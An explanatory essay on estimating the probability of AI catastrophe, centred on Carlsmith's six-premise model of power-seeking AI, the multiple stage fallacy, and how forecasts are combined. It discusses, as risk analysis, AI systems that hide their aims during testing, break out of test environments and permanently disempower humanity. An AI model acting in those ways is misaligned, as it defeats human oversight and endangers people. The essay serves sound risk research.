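# Deriving the probability of an AI catastrophe from a model of the future, and the limits of listing every scenario

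## What it means to derive the probability of an AI catastrophe

A deductive estimate is a probability derived from a model of how an event would come about, rather than from how often similar events have happened. For an AI catastrophe, the model has to cover how AI will develop, how companies, governments and the public will respond, and which outcomes count as catastrophic. Some researchers count only human extinction, while others include the death of a tenth of humanity or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. If the model is right, the probability follows by arithmetic. Critics answer that nobody should trust such a model, because nobody can list all the developments and responses that matter.

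### Three ways to support a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. An inductive estimate extrapolates from past cases. A motor insurer, for example, looks up the accident records of similar drivers. The answer may vary by about a fifth depending on which drivers the insurer chooses, but that is good enough for insurance. A deductive estimate follows from a model. A subjective estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, without a derivation that others can check.

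Induction from past events provides little basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it. They concede that forecasting other events differs only in degree, since no event has a single correct set of precedents.

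Their example of a successful deduction is from Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, in which Sherlock Holmes says before a stakeout that the chance of catching the suspect is two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is smashing six busts of Napoleon because one contains a jewel, and that he doesn't know which one. We can reconstruct the fraction from the plot. Four busts are already broken, and the man kept going after the third, so the jewel was in the fourth, fifth or sixth, with equal probability. If it was in the fourth, he has it and will stay at home. Otherwise he will go next to the nearer of the two remaining houses, where Holmes is waiting. This calculation assumes that the thief has no other options. If he had a one-in-four chance of spotting the police and turning back, the chance of catching him would drop to a half, even though the odds of where the jewel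 is would be the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception outside fiction: asteroid impacts. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, so they can fit the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency and extend it to larger impacts that nobody has seen. They can use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The fitted relation then gives the frequency of impacts at that energy, which is the risk. If such impacts came once in a million years, the chance in any one century would be about one in ten thousand.

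A curve is much less useful without the physics behind it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, which found a regular pattern in which attacks with higher death tolls are rarer. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will exterminate humanity within fifty years. The blogger advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude, the extrapolation covers seven more, and a slight downward bend in the curve would cut the answer a thousandfold. Even for asteroids, no curve gives the chance that people would manage to deflect one.

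For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and Narayanan and Kapoor find no theory of either to rely on. Several forecasters have assumed that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, and have then assumed a figure for the brain. Both assumptions are far less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation. Even if both were correct, they would only establish how much computing power the technology needs, not whether its makers would lose control of it. A forecaster must also allow for the possibility that the model itself is wrong, and even with better data, the probability of that cannot be derived from the model.

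This argument is a strong case against giving a precise figure for the whole path from today's AI to catastrophe, but a weaker one against modelling parts of that path. It leaves open how much we could learn about the overall probability from modelling some of the parts. Narayanan and Kapoor present the argument as an empirical claim, which future theory could overturn.

### The judgements now in circulation

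On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) lists other estimates: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. The estimates cover different events, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable" while adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford,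 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

Larger forecasting exercises at least define the catastrophe. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked its panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In September 2026 the institute added the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts a similar question to four leading AI models and reports the median of their answers. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a short rationale with its probability, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The AIRO figures below, and the panel's figures without either assumption, come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic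 Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four AI models' answers for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. Hubinger's estimate is further from the experts' than the percentages alone show, because his event is narrower. Extinction is a special case of losing a tenth of humanity, and his decade ends well before 2050, so anyone who accepts the panel's 2% must put Hubinger's event at 2% or less.

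Estimates also change with a lower threshold for catastrophe and a different assumption about human behaviour. In a survey from the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. With pragmatic countermeasures in place, the experts judged only five of the risks that likely to turn catastrophic.

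Discussion does not seem to close such gaps. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and rewarded them for persuading one another. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument neither camp had materially moved the other. Changing the form of the question affected answers more than the arguments did. The organisers also surveyed college graduates, whose median answer for AI-caused extinction was 2%. They then showed members of the same sample some examples of rare events, such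 as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

### Why anyone wants a derived number

Forecasters' accuracy so far gives little help in deciding whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports essentially no correlation between accuracy on those questions and views about long-term risk.

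Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect little help from forecasters' track records, even in principle. Suppose two forecasters answer different sets of questions and both know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this floor matters for one question in a hundred. On those questions it lowers the expected score by roughly 0.01 under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, so the average loss per question is of the order of one in ten thousand. Chance variation in the scores would hide a loss that small until the forecasters had answered about a hundred million questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the noise would cancel and something like a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still more than a forecaster could answer in a lifetime.

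A derivation needs no such record, because other people can inspect its steps. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a government wants to restrict what people may do, such as by limiting the open release of AI models, because it then owes an explanation to those who lose out. (Whether policy should rest on such numbers at all is a separate dispute.) In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a 2020 study of how researchers put numbers on threats to human survival, Beard, Rowe and Fox add practical uses: comparing dangers, weighing a remedy against the new risks it brings, and finding the step at which prevention would do the most good. In their literature review, every source on the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

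### The arithmetic of a derivation

The basic tool is conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For events A and B,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If 20 of 100 equally likely futures contain rapid AI progress, and one of those 20 also contains a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe given rapid progress is 0.01 / 0.20, or 5%. The expert panel's figures for slow and rapid progress are also conditional probabilities.

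Turned round, the definition gives the chain rule, which multiplies the steps of a path:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

In a conjunctive model, catastrophe requires several conditions to hold together. The probability of catastrophe is the product of the conditions' probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it, so probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's calculation for AI has this form. The result follows deductively from the probabilities he assigns, but those probabilities are his own subjective judgements. Estimates with the same structure can still differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but the results are more than seven orders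 of magnitude apart.

The chain rule follows a single path. To combine several futures, an analyst uses the law of total probability. It requires an exhaustive partition, a set of cases S₁, S₂ and so on of which exactly one must come true:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | S₁) × P(S₁) + P(catastrophe | S₂) × P(S₂) + …

Suppose slow progress had a 75% chance and rapid progress 25%. The panel's figures for 2050 would then combine to 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, exactly its median without an assumption. The same weights give 4% for 2100, where the panel's median is 5%. Part of the mismatch may lie in the medians, since, as Beard and colleagues warn, median answers to separate questions need not combine into the median answer to the whole. But the two cases are not exhaustive either. In the panel's slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant, and in its rapid one AI matches or surpasses the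 best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, which leaves a great deal of room in between. (A scenario is one described course of events, from a starting condition to an outcome.)

An analyst can always complete a list of scenarios by adding a residual case, "everything not listed". Suppose slow progress has a probability of 40%, rapid progress 20% and the residual 40%, and the probability of catastrophe by 2050 is 1% under slow progress, 5% under rapid progress and r in the residual case. The overall probability is then 0.4 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.4 × r = 1.4% + 0.4r. To get a number from this, the analyst has to estimate r, the risk in futures the list doesn't describe.

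### Fault trees, event trees and the word "deductive"

Engineers draw these calculations as trees. A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or" gates. Suppose that monitoring of an AI agent fails with probability 10% and the shutdown mechanism fails independently with probability 20%. If harm requires both failures, its probability is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If either failure is enough, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, fourteen times as high. The "or" version is a disjunctive model, in which any one of several routes leads to catastrophe.

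An event tree starts with one event and branches into the events that could follow. For example, the first event might be an agent breaking out of its test environment. If the operators miss the breakout 10% of the time, and an agent they miss does serious damage 30% of the time, then the probability that a breakout is missed and leads to serious damage is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%.

Engineers draw a narrower distinction between deductive and inductive methods than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* describes fault tree analysis as a "deductive method", and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) also groups it with deductive methods. Engineers call it deductive because the analyst starts from the failure and reasons back to its causes. They class event trees as inductive because those run from a particular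 fault to its effects. An event tree for AI catastrophe would produce a deductive estimate in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense by a method that engineers call inductive.

In the commission's handbook, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advise analysts who want a failure probability to break a system down into components for which they can get failure data. Failure records exist for a reactor's valves and pumps, but there are few for the decisive steps in an AI catastrophe, so analysts tend to fall back on judgement for the probabilities at the bottom of the tree.

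Vesely and colleagues also discuss where a model should end, using a desk telephone as an example. If the bell is too quiet to hear from across the house, the analyst can model the telephone alone. If there is static on the line, the model might need to include the wires out to the pole and beyond. The outer boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is, and the smallest parts it distinguishes determine how detailed it is. For AI, an analyst has to decide whether to include rival companies, regulators, voters and armies, any of which might prevent a disaster or hasten one.

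A full causal model includes every development and response that could change the probability of the outcome, and how they affect one another. A partial model covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen or be prevented, and the uncertainty about what it leaves out is called completeness uncertainty. To assess deductive estimates of AI risk, we need to know what a full causal model would have to contain, whether anyone could build one, and, if not, what a partial model can still establish. In the example with the residual, r could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the probability of catastrophe by 2050 has a lower bound of 1.4% and an upper bound of 41.4%. The true probability must lie within these bounds if the stated assumptions hold, but those assumptions include three made-up weights.

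## Multiplying the steps on the way to catastrophe

Few people have published a model of AI catastrophe that someone else could recalculate. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the pseudonymous health economist Froolow describes searching the archives of two forums where people discuss AI risk for any account that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave each one a probability. Froolow found eleven, which were Joseph Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put other numbers on Carlsmith's steps. The debate over whether multiplying steps is a sound way to estimate the risk has therefore largely been about Carlsmith's calculation.

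### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers only disasters in which AI systems that people have lost control of permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He excludes disasters in which people use obedient AI systems to do terrible things. He gives six premises and assigns each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

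Carlsmith's first premise is that building APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) becomes possible and affordable. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, and has a reasonably accurate picture of what it could do with power over people. He gives this premise a 65% probability. The number comes from his forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in his report, and he invites readers with other forecasts to use their own.

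He gives 80% to the second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. Many of the jobs people want AI to do seem to need planning and an understanding of the wider world. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that these jobs don't need those abilities and that collections of specialised programs do them instead.

Carlsmith gives 40% to the third premise, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive enough to deploy. A system is "safe" here if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it meets in use. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to make a system safe in every conceivable situation, but it only has to be safe in the situations it actually meets, and its developers can limit its abilities and monitor it. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems, and fear of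 lawsuits and public anger to make companies wary of the rest. The remaining risk comes from systems that hide their aims during testing, and from developers who knowingly take the risk because the product is profitable or a rival is about to release one.

The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith puts the probability at 65%. If the third premise is true, people are already building dangerous systems that somebody will be tempted to use. But he expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react, and companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent a loss that large.

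The fifth premise is that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. This is far worse than a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith gives it 40%. The last premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilisation. He gives it 95%, but says he hasn't thought about it very much.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 21%. Including the next two lowers the product to 5.4%, and the sixth lowers it to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises.

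Small changes in the inputs change the total a lot. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points gives a product of 12.0%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Hardly anyone could say whether their confidence that alignment will be hard is 40% or 50%, and imprecision of that size in each input is enough to change the total by a factor of almost seven. When Carlsmith put in his own low and high values, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

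Some inputs are also out of date. A reader who thinks that events since 2021 have settled the first two premises can set both to 100%, and the probabilities of the other four then multiply to 9.9%. This is slightly less than double Carlsmith's original figure, so faster AI progress can't double the figure unless it also raises the probabilities of the later premises. It might well do so, since fast progress leaves less time to find and fix faults.

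### What the reviewers disagreed about

In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that employed Carlsmith, asked outside readers of the draft for rough probabilities, which it preferred to words such as "plausible". One of those who replied was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone. His off-the-cuff numbers for the six premises appear below beside Carlsmith's.

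| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | First five raised by ten points | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous, attractive ones | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 95% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 50% | 95% |
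| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **12.0%** | **69%** |

A later project collected the reviewers' answers and found a median of 9.15%. It also fitted a distribution to the answers for each premise and multiplied random draws from the six distributions. Half of the products were below 1% and a tenth were above 15%. A few reviewers left some steps blank because they did not accept that the question divides up this way.

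Because the totals vary so much, a reader can learn little about the risk from them. The steps are more informative because they show where people disagree. Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and two premises together account for more than a fivefold difference: that safe systems are much harder to build, and that humanity fails to contain the damage. Froolow later found a similar pattern in a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. The 14 who called themselves experts gave much the same answers as everyone else except on containment, where they put the chance of failure at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group.

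On containment, Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how people react to a scare. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published with Carlsmith's replies, Soares calls the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bets that civilisation will still fail to stop the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that changed the course of nuclear power. He also thinks that if an AI system tried to kill everyone and killed fifty million people, countries would ban the research and threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares partly concedes this but doubts that they would get the chance. He thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would be only slightly weaker than one able to kill everybody, and that developers might get from one to the other in a weekend.

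Arithmetic can't settle that. Soares also objects to the method, and his objection would apply even if he and Carlsmith agreed on the facts.

### The multiple stage fallacy

The complaint goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI, and a forecast about the 2016 American election. The statistician Nate Silver had argued that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination, with about an even chance at each, which made his overall chance tiny. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* made this the standard example of the error. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains that Silver's reasoning would still have given Trump only a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance after he had passed the first four stages, even though he had by then repeatedly beaten expectations, which was good evidence that the expectations were wrong.

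Yudkowsky's charge has three parts, and they call for different remedies.

The list of steps may include conditions that catastrophe does not require, as Carlsmith's does. People might deploy a dangerous system by accident even though it did not look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without much incentive. Participants at a workshop on Carlsmith's argument thought the condition of a trillion dollars of damage fit poorly with several scenarios, such as a quiet takeover by manipulation and economic pressure, which need not cause visible damage first. The product is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070, as Carlsmith says. He would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes, and told Soares that he doubts they account for anywhere near half of the total probability. If they did account for half, the total would be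 about 10%, still far below 69%.

Another part of the charge, which Yudkowsky puts first, is that people fail to update on the earlier steps. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes him as saying that a forecaster at a late stage must assume a world in which "every prior stage went through". For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The chance of heads on a single toss is 75%, and multiplying six of these together gives 18%. But the true chance of six heads is just over 50%, because a two-headed coin always lands heads. After five heads the coin is almost certainly two-headed, and the chance of heads on the sixth toss is 98%.

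Soares thinks that if the future passes through the first few stages that somebody named in advance, whatever led them to name those stages was probably a good guide, so the remaining probabilities should be very high. Carlsmith partly agrees. He says hidden causes such as very fast progress or general incompetence in governments could push several premises the same way. But he sees no reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when the systems arrive or on how well society responds. If he is right, no single hidden cause connects all the premises, though one may connect some of them.

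The last part of the charge is that people who want to sound reasonable avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so the number of steps largely determines the final probability. With an even chance at every step, six steps give 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three steps give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Soares observes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a version that has only three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity (20%). The product is 4.6%. If the number of premises were lowering his answer, the shorter list should have produced a much higher one, but the test is weak because he already had the first answer in mind and was trying to be consistent with it. The two answers are still slightly inconsistent. The short version drops the requirement of strong incentives,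 so it describes a broader event and cannot be less likely, yet its product is half a percentage point lower. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, and took the drop as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy too.

### What the chain rule does and does not guarantee

Defenders of the method reply that the multiplication is valid because the chain rule is a theorem. If the answer is too low, they argue, the inputs must be wrong or the list must describe too narrow an event, and the critic should say which. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer whom Yudkowsky had singled out for a calculation about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), answered that all his probabilities were already conditional but that he hadn't made this clear enough.

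Carlsmith adds that some claims really are long conjunctions. The chance that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery, is tiny, and splitting it into parts is the right way to see that. A forecaster who gives a single number for a complicated event may be hiding the parts. Carlsmith holds that an argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, and that the skill is in finding a breakdown that matches it. That seems right, but it means we can't use the arithmetic to judge whether a breakdown is good.

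A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog recently reviewed a book by Yudkowsky and Soares and estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, then 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can defeat humanity. He knew about the fallacy and said he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones.

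Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, argued that calling a number conditional does not make it so, and that the reviewer had defended his numbers partly by taking a general, sceptical view of each step separately, the habit the warning is about. Harms also shows that the same habit can produce alarm. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because that feels like a modest number. The result is a 63% chance of extinction, which, like the reviewer's answer, has little to do with AI.

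There is one piece of data on whether the steps are correlated. A writer on the forum LessWrong converted the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers to log-odds (a scale that spreads out probabilities close to 0 and 100%) and calculated the correlation between every pair of steps. Of the 15 pairs among the six steps, 13 had a positive correlation. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time. But the signs are not independent, because the same dozen or so people supply all the answers and each step appears in five pairs. The writer also had to leave out one reviewer and assume some of Soares's numbers, and advised readers to put almost no trust in the significance test.

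Taken at face value, the correlations suggest that people who worry more about one step tend to worry more about the others. A reviewer can apply the chain rule perfectly and still be gloomier than a colleague at every step, so the correlations don't show that anyone conditioned badly. They also don't show that the events themselves are linked. But they matter when combining several people's answers. If one reviewer says 90% at all six steps and another says 10%, their totals are 53% and almost zero, which average 27%. Averaging their answers at each step first gives 50% per step and a total of 1.6%.

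### Counting what survival requires

Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of ways things could go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replies that this doesn't check the original estimate. If catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, survival needs only one of them to go right, so moderate probabilities for each will make survival look nearly certain. For example, if each of the six has an even chance of going right, the chance of survival comes out at 63 in 64.

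Soares proposes reversing the structure, so that survival is the outcome with many requirements. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions sound at least as moderate as Carlsmith's, and multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Catastrophe is now disjunctive, since any one failure is enough, and its probability is 77.5%. Soares says these aren't his real numbers. He wants to show that choosing which outcome has to meet all the conditions can settle the answer before anybody has thought about AI.

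Lifland makes a related objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks people give lower estimates of the risk when asked the first question.

The weak point of Soares's version is its claim that humanity survives only if all three conditions hold. Carlsmith replies that there must be some chance of surviving with less than twenty years of preparation, or with a mediocre research community and an easy problem. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and survives 30% of the time otherwise, the chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. Unnecessary conditions make survival look too unlikely here, just as they make catastrophe look too unlikely in Carlsmith's list.

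Which version suits AI depends on what one thinks happens by default, and neither list contains an argument for the default it assumes. Soares's structure is natural if many developers will have dangerous systems and any one of them can end the world, because safety then needs a lot to go right. Carlsmith's is natural if there are many ways to avoid catastrophe despite mistakes, as there have been with earlier dangers.

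### A model with more structure

Members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, which collected the reviewers' answers, rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program that shows a model as a diagram of linked variables. A user can enter six probabilities, or pick those of any reviewer, and see how likely events are to reach each step.

The model can replace each single number in the multiplication with a distribution that reflects how much the reviewers disagreed. It also lets the user weigh Carlsmith's argument against broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of doom have failed, how accurate futurists have been, and what has happened when a more capable species arrived. The user decides how much each of these should count, so the result still depends on judgement, though the model makes that judgement visible.

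The Analytica model keeps Carlsmith's chain at its centre. The workshop participants found the later steps hard to estimate because each covers very different worlds. Even if safe systems are hard to build, some developers may have built them and be using them for defence. In other worlds, a series of accidents has led to strict controls, or a dangerous system has appeared so suddenly that nobody has had time to respond. Estimating the probability of the trillion dollars of damage requires estimating it in each of these worlds and weighting the results by how likely each world is.

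The weights on the possible worlds then change from one step to the next. Suppose that, once the first three premises hold, people have had a serious warning and responded to it in half of the possible worlds, but not in the other half. Let the chance of a trillion dollars of damage be 40% in the warned worlds and 90% in the unwarned ones, which averages to Carlsmith's 65%. Unwarned worlds then make up 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%, of the worlds where the damage occurs. Now let the chance of total disempowerment after such damage be 20% in warned worlds and 50% in unwarned ones. The right probability for the fifth premise is 0.31 × 20% + 0.69 × 50%, or about 41%. Someone who still treated the two kinds of world as equally common would get 35%.

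The mistake is small in this example, but it grows if warnings make more of a difference. Adding the warnings to the model as a separate branch fixes it, because the calculation then includes the update. But each branch needs its own probabilities, and there is even less evidence for those than for the original six.

### Why "Dissolving AI Risk" arrived at 1.6%

When the MTAIR group replaced Carlsmith's six probabilities with distributions and made each one more and more uncertain, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%. Oddly, greater uncertainty seems to make the world safer. But if the argument instead assumes that catastrophe happens unless six problems are solved, the same uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous.

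Froolow's essay relies on this effect. The 42 people surveyed estimated the probability of each step in a chain much like Carlsmith's, except that it assumed human-level AI would be invented and excluded cases in which someone deliberately orders an AI to do harm. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one multiplied together one randomly chosen answer per step, so the figure for incentives might come from one person and the figure for alignment from another.

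A low pick lowers the product more than high picks can offset. Four picks of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a pick of 100% at the next step leaves the product at 1.3%. As a result, a little over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated odds.

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product (for 5,000 numbers, the 5,000th root), so a few large values count for much less than they do in an ordinary average. Froolow takes the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and converts the result back to a probability. People often pool expert forecasts this way, and there are decent arguments for it. For example, it treats an event and its opposite alike, so forecasts of 1% and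 99% combine to 50%. Froolow defends the choice only mildly and considers the spread of results more important than any summary of it.

Several readers objected that the headline should have been the arithmetic mean. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a house has a 1% or a 49% chance of burning down. Over many such houses, a quarter will burn down, so 25% is the number to use in a bet or an insurance contract. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and an insurer who set premiums by it would go bankrupt. Froolow's own results support the objection. If one simulation in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, those simulations alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, already more than the headline 1.6%.

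The objection is correct if the simulations stand for ways the world might be, which is how the essay describes them. The arithmetic mean of the results is 9.65%, about six times the headline. Uncertainty about the inputs does not lower this number by itself. For any two uncertain quantities,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the arithmetic mean and cov(x, y), the covariance, is positive when the two tend to be high together. If the steps are independent the covariance is zero, and widening the distributions leaves the mean of the product unchanged as long as the mean of each step stays the same. Only the median falls. (Froolow's 18.7% is higher than 9.65% because the "average" answers behind it were themselves geometric means of odds, which come out above the ordinary average when most answers are high and a few are very low.)

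But the covariance is probably not zero. The simulation takes each step from a different person, so it ignores any tendency for people who give a high probability at one step to do the same at others. The reviewers' answers suggest that this tendency exists. If Froolow's respondents resemble the reviewers, keeping each person's answers together would give a mean above 9.65%. When asked directly for the overall risk, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

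Froolow borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when rough calculations suggest there should be many. It works there because Sandberg and his colleagues wanted the probability that the number of civilisations is zero, which rises as the inputs become more uncertain. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, for example, the expected number would be five billion, but there would still be an even chance of none. In Carlsmith's calculation, by contrast, the output is already a probability, and averaging over the uncertainty gives a single probability.

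The spread can still help someone decide what to do. Froolow compares the situation to buying a house in a district where one bad electrician wired some of the homes. The average risk of fire may be 10% a year, but the risk is 1% in most houses and 50% in the rest, so it makes sense to find out first who did the wiring. By the same reasoning, research that shows whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world could be more useful than a better estimate of the average.

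That depends on why the answers differ. Suppose three-quarters of the respondents think alignment is hopeless and a quarter think it is easy. The difficulty may be a fixed fact about the technology that one group is wrong about. Or they may all agree that careful, well-funded developers would succeed and careless ones would fail, and disagree only about who will develop the technology first. In that case, people can still reduce the risk by keeping careless developers from getting the technology. We can't distinguish the two cases using a survey that asks for one number per step.

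## Models of AI progress and how their forecasts have fared

Carlsmith's 65% for his first premise came from a forecast of AI progress. Several groups have tried to derive such forecasts from the causes of progress: computing power ("compute"), the money companies will spend on it, researchers' work, and algorithms that do more with the same hardware. Their models produce a date, or a range of dates, at which AI reaches some level of ability. Forecasts of AI progress have more data behind them than any other part of a deductive estimate, and some are old enough to compare with what happened.

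### Cotra's and Davidson's models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and projected when somebody could afford that much. The projection multiplies three trends:

effective compute = money spent × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra's "biological anchors" report gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. The blogger Scott Alexander later compared its inputs with what happened, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong about algorithms, whose efficiency grew by about 200% a year. She had assumed 30%, based mainly on one paper about a single image-recognition task. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7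 and the higher one by 243, so being close on the other two trends did little to improve the forecast. The forecast also depends on a comparison with the brain, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that modest changes in the estimate of the brain's efficiency can move the forecast by decades.

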